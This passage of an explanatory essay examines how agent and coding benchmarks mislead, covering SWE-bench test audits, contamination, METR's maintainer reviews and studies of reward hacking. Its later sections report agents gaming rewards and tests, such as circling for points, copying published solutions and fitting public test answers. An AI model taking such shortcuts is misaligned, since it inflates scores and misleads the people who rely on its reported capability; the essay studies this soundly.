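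*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that this rarely happens in practice. It studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to make the best predictions from data. Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, and one had over 35,000. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public part, which determines the ranking during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winners.

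Public and private scores generally rose together. If competitors had been fitting the public part, private scores would have stalled while public ones kept rising. In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two percentage points in either direction. Even among the top tenth of submissions, differences were usually small. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had not split its data randomly, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only a few people.

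*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites this study as evidence that public rankings predict private ones. But Roelofs and colleagues' main finding is about the level of scores. They deliberately left out changes in rank because tiny random differences can reorder entries when many have nearly equal scores.

Overfitting and chance are more serious problems in agent competitions than in Kaggle competitions, mainly because agent tests have fewer tasks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as protection against overfitting. With that many, chance typically moves an accuracy of 50% by half a percentage point, compared with 15 points for eleven equally difficult tasks. Agent tests are small partly because they are expensive. Running a leading model once through a common software-repair benchmark costs several hundred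 dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), while scoring a file of Kaggle predictions costs almost nothing.

The hidden tasks in an agent competition also tend to be few and hand-written, rather than a random half of one large collection, so they may differ from the public tasks in difficulty or in the skills they need. And an agent may behave differently each time it runs, whereas a Kaggle entry is usually a fixed list of predictions. The CODS results are too few to show whether agent developers overfit more than Kaggle competitors, but they show that the reassuring results from Kaggle shouldn't be extended to a test with eleven tasks.

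### Ranking by predictive validity

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (June 2026), Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They describe three ways to measure it. The first is to rank agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and check whether the order holds on the rest. The second is to rank them on all but one kind of equipment and check whether the order holds on the remaining kind. The third and most demanding is to change the tasks by rewording requests, renaming machines, shifting dates or adding irrelevant details.

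The paper also states what results would count against its position. For example, if the rank correlation reached 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, ordinary rankings would transfer well enough to make the proposal unnecessary. Stating this in advance is useful, but a competition the size of CODS is too small to settle whether the correlation is that high. With eleven agents, even a true correlation of 0.9 would produce an estimate below 0.85 more than a quarter of the time.

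The paper also proposes a formula for ranking agents, because predictive validity is a correlation across many agents and can't be calculated for a single one. The formula takes an agent's average score and subtracts penalties for how much its rank varies between tests and how widely its scores are spread over tasks. The spread is the interquartile range, which is the distance between the top of the lowest quarter of scores and the bottom of the highest quarter. If tasks are simply passed or failed, the spread penalty can fall on the better agent. An agent that passes 70% of tasks has a range of 1, the maximum, while one that passes only 20% has a range of 0. The paper does not test the formula, and its weights have yet to be fitted.

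The proposal is more convincing as a way to compare benchmarks. A buyer with pumps to maintain would learn more from a benchmark whose rankings carry over from chillers to pumps than from one whose rankings change when requests are reworded. The paper gives some evidence that equipment and wording affect performance. On PHMForge, a related benchmark, the success rate was 84% on tasks about bearings but 43% on tasks about motors, and it fell from 81% to 49% when requests were vague, as an operator's might be. These results don't show whether the ranking of agents would also change.

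However, all three tests stay within the benchmark, using the same kind of simulated environment and the same scoring methods, so an error in the judge could raise the same agents' scores every time and make the ranking look reliable. They also can't show whether maintenance staff would follow an agent's advice, or how many breakdowns it would prevent. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to results in real use, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. CODS had said it might try the best entries in real industrial settings and compare their plans with experts' plans. Such a trial would come much closer to measuring how useful the agents would be in a factory.

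### Cost, held-out tasks and scaffolds

Rankings can also mislead when they leave out an agent's cost, when developers can prepare their agents for the exact tasks, or when the work of an agent's scaffold is attributed to its model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that early agent benchmarks often left out costs and lacked suitable held-out tasks.

Researchers compared elaborate programming agents with a much simpler method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The simple method called a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one of those agents cost more than 50 times as much. The HumanEval leaderboard showed only accuracy, so readers could easily credit the elaborate designs with gains that retrying alone would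 have produced.

Of 17 agent benchmarks, only five had or planned a held-out set suited to the range of work they were meant to cover, and seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, scored 35.8%, over ten points more than the next. The agent's developers had written rules for the benchmark's particular tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. The rules suited their aim of automating tasks known in advance. But the score is a poor guide for a buyer, because the address rule would fail if the site changed its addresses and would not help on most other sites.

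Kapoor and colleagues also found that many published scores were higher than the best of their own five repeat runs. Developers may have reported lucky runs, but errors in their graders could also explain the higher scores, since some graders had counted failed tasks as successes.

A largely overlapping team then built a common system for testing agents and used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, for example, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 ranks higher on accuracy, but a company with thousands of routine analyses to run might reasonably choose o4-mini. The team also found that a higher reasoning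 setting left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Scaffolds affected both cost and rank. On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Two combinations of model and scaffold differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. Ndzomga found that rankings mostly hold when the scaffold changes, but that finding concerns whole sets of agents. A buyer choosing between two models may still find that the better one depends on the scaffold.

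In one case, the researchers used a scaffold from the official software of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that gives the model a few worked examples. Some of these examples were actual benchmark tasks. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the agents' logs, and they discarded the results.

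## Software repair: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

The maintenance competition did not show whether the people who run chillers would act on an agent's advice. In software, the equivalent decision is often made in public. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read and improve, and their maintainers decide whether to accept each proposed change. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for programming agents, takes its tasks from such projects but scores the answers with automatic tests. Researchers have audited those tests, and METR has asked maintainers to review changes that passed them, so the score can be compared with a human decision about the same code.

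### How an old bug becomes a task

Many of these projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users who find a bug describe it in an "issue". Someone with a fix submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the code. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the project. Careful contributors also include tests, short programs that check whether the bug is gone, in the pull request.

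For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It doesn't see the tests or the human fix. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The human fixes edit about 33 lines on average.

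The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The tests that failed before the human fix must now pass, as evidence that the bug is gone. The tests that passed both before and after the human fix must still pass, as evidence that the patch broke nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

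This grader took little work to build because contributors had already written the tests. But each contributor wrote tests to check their own fix, sometimes after a discussion with the maintainers that the agent isn't shown.

### The Verified subset

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The project decided to retire the setting, and the test checks for a warning in the exact words that contributors settled on in the pull request. An agent would fail the test if it made the setting work or wrote the warning in its own words.

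OpenAI thought such tasks made models look less capable than they were. It worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a correct solution. In total, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified, a subset it released in August 2024.

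With the best scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, since fewer than a tenth of those in Verified would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The subset covers a rather narrow range of software. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

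### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Over six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

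In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

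The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common among them than among the rest. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't be impossible to pass, but some may be too lenient.

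The same report presents evidence of contamination. The tests for one Django task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting might have been added around version 4.1. That was correct, and the model could only have known it from later material about Django. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

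OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that one fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames in Django when given only the task's ID.

These examples show that the material was in the models' training data, but not how much it raised their scores. A model that recalls a fix under questioning might not use it in an ordinary test, or might have solved the task without it. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure for the effect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not publish its judgments on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores with the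 flawed tasks removed.

Later scores suggest that the missing details were no longer much of an obstacle. The archived results of Vals AI, a company that tests models, list Claude Opus 5 at 90% or higher in every category of difficulty. That is about 97% overall, or about 16 failures. Even if all 16 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model passed at least 66 of them. Either many of the flawed tasks could still be solved as written, or the model guessed or had memorized what the descriptions left out. The score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

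### SWE-Bench Pro and a withdrawn recommendation

In the February report, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

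OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In the first, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, it is a share of the whole public set, though neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

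Some tests were as strict as those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tasks had vague or misleading descriptions. A smaller group of tasks had tests that checked too little. The agents put this group at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put it at 9.4%.

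The top model probably didn't solve every task it passed from the description alone. By the agents' count, about 170 of the 731 tasks had flaws that worked against a correct solution, leaving 561 without such flaws. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the model must have passed at least 26 of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed some of those solutions and remembered or copied others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had taken the answer from a project's recorded history.

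Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents in mid-June, which changed the ranking. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. The replacement raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

### Strict tests, weak tests and memory

Overly strict tests lower scores, while weak tests and contamination raise them, so these errors can offset each other. Suppose an agent can correctly fix 60 of 100 bugs. Strict tests reject 10 of its correct fixes, weak tests accept 6 of its wrong ones, and it has memorized the original fixes for 4 bugs that it couldn't have solved otherwise. Its score is 60 − 10 + 6 + 4 = 60, which accurately measures its ability even though 20 of the individual results are misleading. If the benchmark's developers corrected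 only the strict tests, the score would rise to 70 and become less accurate.

Strict tests can also reward memorization. If no agent can guess the name `get_annotation`, they all lose the same point and their ranking doesn't change. But if one model has memorized the name from its training data, it gains a point over an equally skilled model that hasn't.

An audit's method affects which kind of flaw it finds. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which appeared the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, reviewed 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found that the most common problem was tests that were too lenient. One task, for example, asks for registration without an email address, but its tests always supply one. OpenAI's reviewers found lenient tests in a minority of the broken tasks. OpenAI's filter may have missed many tasks with lenient tests, because it used models' failed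 attempts to find suspicious tasks, and lenient tests produce few failures.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for wrong patches among 877 that had passed Verified's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of the projects' available tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They also built a tool that searches for an input on which an agent's patch and the human fix behave differently, and it found one for 260 patches.

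A different result may still be correct, because an issue may not specify what should happen in every case. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which reviews this evidence, therefore treats any estimate for all 877 patches with caution. The 22 wrong patches still show that some bugs counted as solved were not, even on tasks that three developers had approved.

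### What maintainers made of code that passed

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes in response to 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. METR's per-model counts add up to 265 changes that passed the tests, so apparently the other 31 failed and METR used them only for a side check.

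METR put each change into a private copy of the project as it was when the issue was open. The maintainers either accepted the change or requested changes to it, and gave their main reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered a human fix. Two of METR's decisions favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because the agents' instructions had not called for proper ones.

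The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged every one of them. METR used this rate to allow for disagreement between reviewers:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

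On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 22.7%, which the adjustment raises to 33.4% by dividing by 0.68. METR says maintainers would not merge "roughly half" of the changes that passed. The averages imply that this share was about 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

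The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human-written fixes. The 95% interval for the acceptance rate for human-written fixes is about 54% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere between 15 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include it. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. If they recognised some of the old fixes and approved them for that reason, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the real gap is smaller.

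METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which is debatable given how many strict tests OpenAI had found. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks and found valid changes for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with valid changes among those failures could be as high as 19%, and METR had not selected the changes at random. Correcting for the observed rate made little difference to the results.

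### Why maintainers said no

Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

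Maintainers' demands for finishing touches don't fully explain the gap. When METR also counted changes that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human fixes met, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

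| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by either standard, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. The Spearman correlation between the two columns of horizons is about 0.46. METR warns that these horizon estimates are unstable because Verified has few long tasks. Five models are also too few to measure rank agreement. Still, the table gives a buyer some reason to doubt that a lead of a few points on the tests means more usable code.

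The evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are included. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Even a real difference wouldn't necessarily mean that the tests were becoming a worse guide to acceptance, because an adjusted acceptance rate that was always 58% of the test score would also rise more slowly.

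METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after the first review, and METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. All the changes came from one scaffold, and the gap varied widely between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest.

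### A smaller study with longer tasks

METR had found a larger gap in its August 2025 study. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, which it had used in its experiment on developers' speed. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval: plus or minus 19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and considered none ready to merge.

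Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. If maintainers accept 39% of passing changes, as the later study's unadjusted averages imply, there is about a one in seven chance that they would reject all four, so the two results are compatible. The earlier study was also more demanding. Its human-written fixes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and reviewers counted missing tests and documentation as faults. All four passing changes had inadequate tests, three had inadequate documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly.

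METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make an agent's test-passing change mergeable, while the original contributors took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves. A change that maintainers reject can therefore still be useful as a draft, but neither the test score nor the acceptance rate reflects this. METR describes the 26-minute estimate as very rough because it came from comparing the agent's work with the human version, not from the original contributors.

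### Counting real merges

Another way to measure acceptance is to count how many of agents' pull requests real projects merge. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 45% for GitHub's Copilot, 66% for Claude and 67% for Cursor, and a higher one for Codex. These rates are hard to compare because the agents did different jobs for different people, and acceptance varies with the job. Codex's rate for documentation changes was 92%, and maintenance work in general was accepted more often than bug fixes or new features.

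The people who decide whether to merge an agent's change are often not independent either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. Projects merged 57% of them, but the person who ran the agent also did the merging in 81% of the merged cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. People merged 209 of these changes within an hour, nearly always without commenting. Acceptance also depends on a project's habits. Among software libraries, 59% merged every such change they received and 24% merged none.

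Rejection can also have little to do with the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 attempted fixes and lists timing and workflow problems as causes, along with failing tests and incomplete solutions. Real merge rates therefore can't simply replace a benchmark score. METR's review was hypothetical, but its maintainers had not run the agents themselves and judged several models on the same bugs.

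### Newer models and tests of quality

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Researchers testing later models have tried to score code quality as well as function, but mostly with language models as judges instead of maintainers.

Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, reports two success rates for each model. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a "basic" rate, for passing tests of what the code does, and a "tasteful" rate, which also takes account of bloated code and the project's usual practices. Claude Opus 5 had a clear lead on the basic rate, at 62.1%, but its tasteful rate was 34.7%, tied with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the three models succeeded on 33 tasks by the tasteful measure, but only 13 of those tasks were the same for all three. A panel of two language models scored the quality, so the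 usefulness of the tasteful rate depends on how well their scores match a maintainer's judgment.

Other researchers have tried to improve the tests. *SWE-sweep* (2026) describes a benchmark that leaves out tasks whose tests require an exact error message or a particular helper function. Four people reviewed a sample of 50 of its bugs, and for each bug, at least three of them found the tests appropriate. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns the extra demands that maintainers make during review into automated tests and scores them separately from the bug fix. This avoids relying on a model's judgment, but it works only for demands that a test can check.

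FrontierCode comes closest to measuring whether a maintainer would merge the change, which is METR's question. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin and so has an interest in how people measure such agents. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Programs and language models grade the agents' work. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. A change scores 0 if it breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential.

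In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The score also includes partial credit for quality, and the tasks are deliberately difficult, so these figures are not estimates of how often a maintainer would accept the models' work. Opus 5.5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 10 points on the previous version and by 28 on this one, which suggests that less demanding tests can hide large differences between models.

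Criteria for quality can also be too strict. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function to print warnings throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same as in the maintainer's preferred version, but the change failed. There is a good reason to print every line through the function, since a later edit to it might otherwise send the lines to different places. But another maintainer might well have accepted the change, since METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged.

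## Points earned without doing the task: from a boat race to audits of agent benchmarks

Some of the flawed software tests in SWE-Bench Pro accept wrong solutions. An agent may pass such a test by accident, but one trained to raise its score may also find such a flaw and base its whole strategy on exploiting it. The best-known example comes from a boat race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a computer game in which boats race around a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI trained the agent to collect as many points as possible. The agent found a secluded lagoon where it could drive in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it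 averaged 20% more points than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed that points would reflect racing. For human players they probably did, because someone trying to win passes the targets on the way, so a player who gets further usually has more points. But this holds only among players who are trying to race. Suppose the course has 40 targets and takes two minutes, and the three targets in the lagoon reappear every six seconds. A boat that finishes the course hits at most 40 targets, while one that spends the two minutes in the lagoon can hit 60. Comparing human racers would not reveal this, because none of them would stay in the lagoon, but an agent that tries many ways of driving and keeps whatever earns points has no reason to leave it.

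DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain a risk of "reward shaping", giving an agent points along the way so that it learns faster. The tenth of a point for each step to the right in Frozen Lake could have the same effect. On ice that isn't slippery, an agent could earn 1.3 points by walking straight to the goal, but about 5 by walking back and forth for all 100 moves. One remedy is to give each square a fixed value and score each move as the value of the square the agent enters minus the value of the one it leaves. Each step to the left then loses a tenth of a point, so a round trip earns nothing. The designer still has to write a final reward that matches the real goal, which can be hard.

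### Larger networks, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether such problems grow as agents become more capable. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each, they defined the reward they intended and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. They trained agents on a proxy and then measured how well the agents did on the intended reward.

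The proxies were flawed in three ways. Some weighted the right goals wrongly, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. Others replaced the goal with a related quantity, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One measured the right kind of thing over too small an area, by monitoring speed only near a junction.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway, among cars controlled by simulated human drivers. The intended reward depends mainly on how long journeys take, but the proxy is average speed. Agents with small neural networks merge, which slows the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp. Suppose there are nineteen cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80. If the car on the ramp stays there, it never completes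 its journey, but the others can drive at 90 and the average rises to 85.5.

For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less of the intended reward even as they did better on the proxy. In four of those five, the intended reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Someone extrapolating from only the smaller agents would not have predicted the drop. Longer training could also reduce the intended reward. In *Riverraid*, agents trained on one of the proxies at first improved on both rewards, then kept improving on the proxy while the intended reward fell.

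Across 30 runs of the same agent, the proxy and intended rewards usually had a clear positive correlation, even in cases where training on the proxy did damage. The only exception was the highway merge, where the correlation was negative. Checking the correlation would therefore have exposed the paper's most striking example but missed others. In those cases, the proxy ranked the runs roughly correctly, but an increase in the proxy reward through training did not bring an increase in the intended reward.

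Whether two of the five results count as failures depends on what one thinks the agent's goal should have been. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the intended reward because it also included the political cost of restricting people who see few signs of illness. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the intended reward measured the patient's costs. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. Many patients would gladly pay more than $1,350 to avoid an emergency visit. The stopped car is a better example of reward hacking, and so are some *Riverraid* agents that exploited a bug in the simulator, much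 as the wall-sliding robots did.

The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they reported in detail performed close to chance, or below it, on at least one of five tests.

All these agents learned by trial and error from a single reward, with no other information about the task's purpose. Current agents are built on language models, which can read the rules and explain what a boat race is, but they still take shortcuts.

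### An audit of 2,385 runs

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July 2026, examines records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. Its method, HackDetect, uses a language model to look for exposure, use and misleading scores. Exposure means that the benchmark gives the agent access to something that could replace the skill being tested, such as a published solution, hidden answers, a predictable pattern in how the tasks were made, revealing feedback or a fault in the grader. Use means that the agent took advantage of it, and a misleading score is one that overstates the skill.

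A task can have a loophole that the agent doesn't use, and a score can be wrong even when the agent exploits nothing. In one task, the agent could have looked at the expected results but wrote a genuine program without doing so. In another, the agent read a book chapter and received full marks without submitting a summary.

Where a suitable comparison exists, the audit measures the inflation as

G = exploited score − intended score

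The exploited score is what the agent got through the shortcut, and the intended score is the result on the same task without it. On Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems from OpenAI, runs that closely followed the paper behind a problem averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403, so G is 0.447. The audit gives four more gaps, from 0.621 to 1.00 for the missing summary. These are five selected cases, one of which the researchers constructed, so they don't show how much a typical score is inflated. The Frontier Science figure also seems to compare runs that copied with runs that didn't. An agent that copied might have solved some of the problems without the paper, in which case blocking access to it would lower the agent's score by less than 0.447.

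The audit's two most prominent results are 67.0% for Frontier Science and 66.7% for AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. They mean different things, because the Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. Those runs came from two models that made 480 attempts each. GPT-5.5 passed 283 times, and HackDetect flagged 65.0% of those passes. Kimi K2.6 passed 211 times, and HackDetect flagged 69.7%. Counting the flagged passes as failures cuts GPT-5.5's success rate from 59% to about 21%, and Kimi's from 44% to about 13%. Both rates fall by roughly two-thirds, though GPT-5.5 stays ahead.

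The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks with a possible shortcut, whether or not an agent took it. The paper describes four of these tasks in detail, and the records show the agent using the shortcut in only one. The abstract's statement that the audit found "reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks is therefore too strong.

Rates elsewhere were much lower. HackDetect flagged 21.7% of the runs it examined from SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers had picked those runs, like the runs from four other benchmarks, because they already looked suspicious. It flagged none of the 820 runs it examined on five test sets. Four of those sets are internal, and the audit's lead team works at the technology company Tencent, so an outside check would be welcome.

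Whether copying from a paper is cheating depends on what the score is for. A chemist who finds the answer in the literature has done the job well, and a company might want an agent that does the same. But the score is then little help in predicting how the agent would do on problems with no published answer, which a research benchmark is supposed to test.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Audits of old runs can't easily measure how often agents take an available shortcut, because benchmarks differ in what they expose. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves. An agent receives a table of data, builds a program that predicts one column, and sees its score on a public test set. It can try again until its time runs out. The researchers then score the final program on hidden data with the shortcut removed.

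There are three kinds of task. In one, the public test data come from the same sources as the training data, for instance the same users. In another, the test set contains near-duplicates of training examples. Both have a genuine pattern to learn, but each value also includes an amount that no honest model could predict for a new case:

value = learnable part + part peculiar to the source or duplicate

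The first task also adds random noise. A program that memorises the noise does very well on the public data but gains nothing on the hidden data. In the third task the labels are coin flips, so a legitimate score is about 50%, and anything reliably higher means that the program has fitted the public answers.

Seven agents attempted 180 tasks each, and language models judging the results classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with shared sources, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

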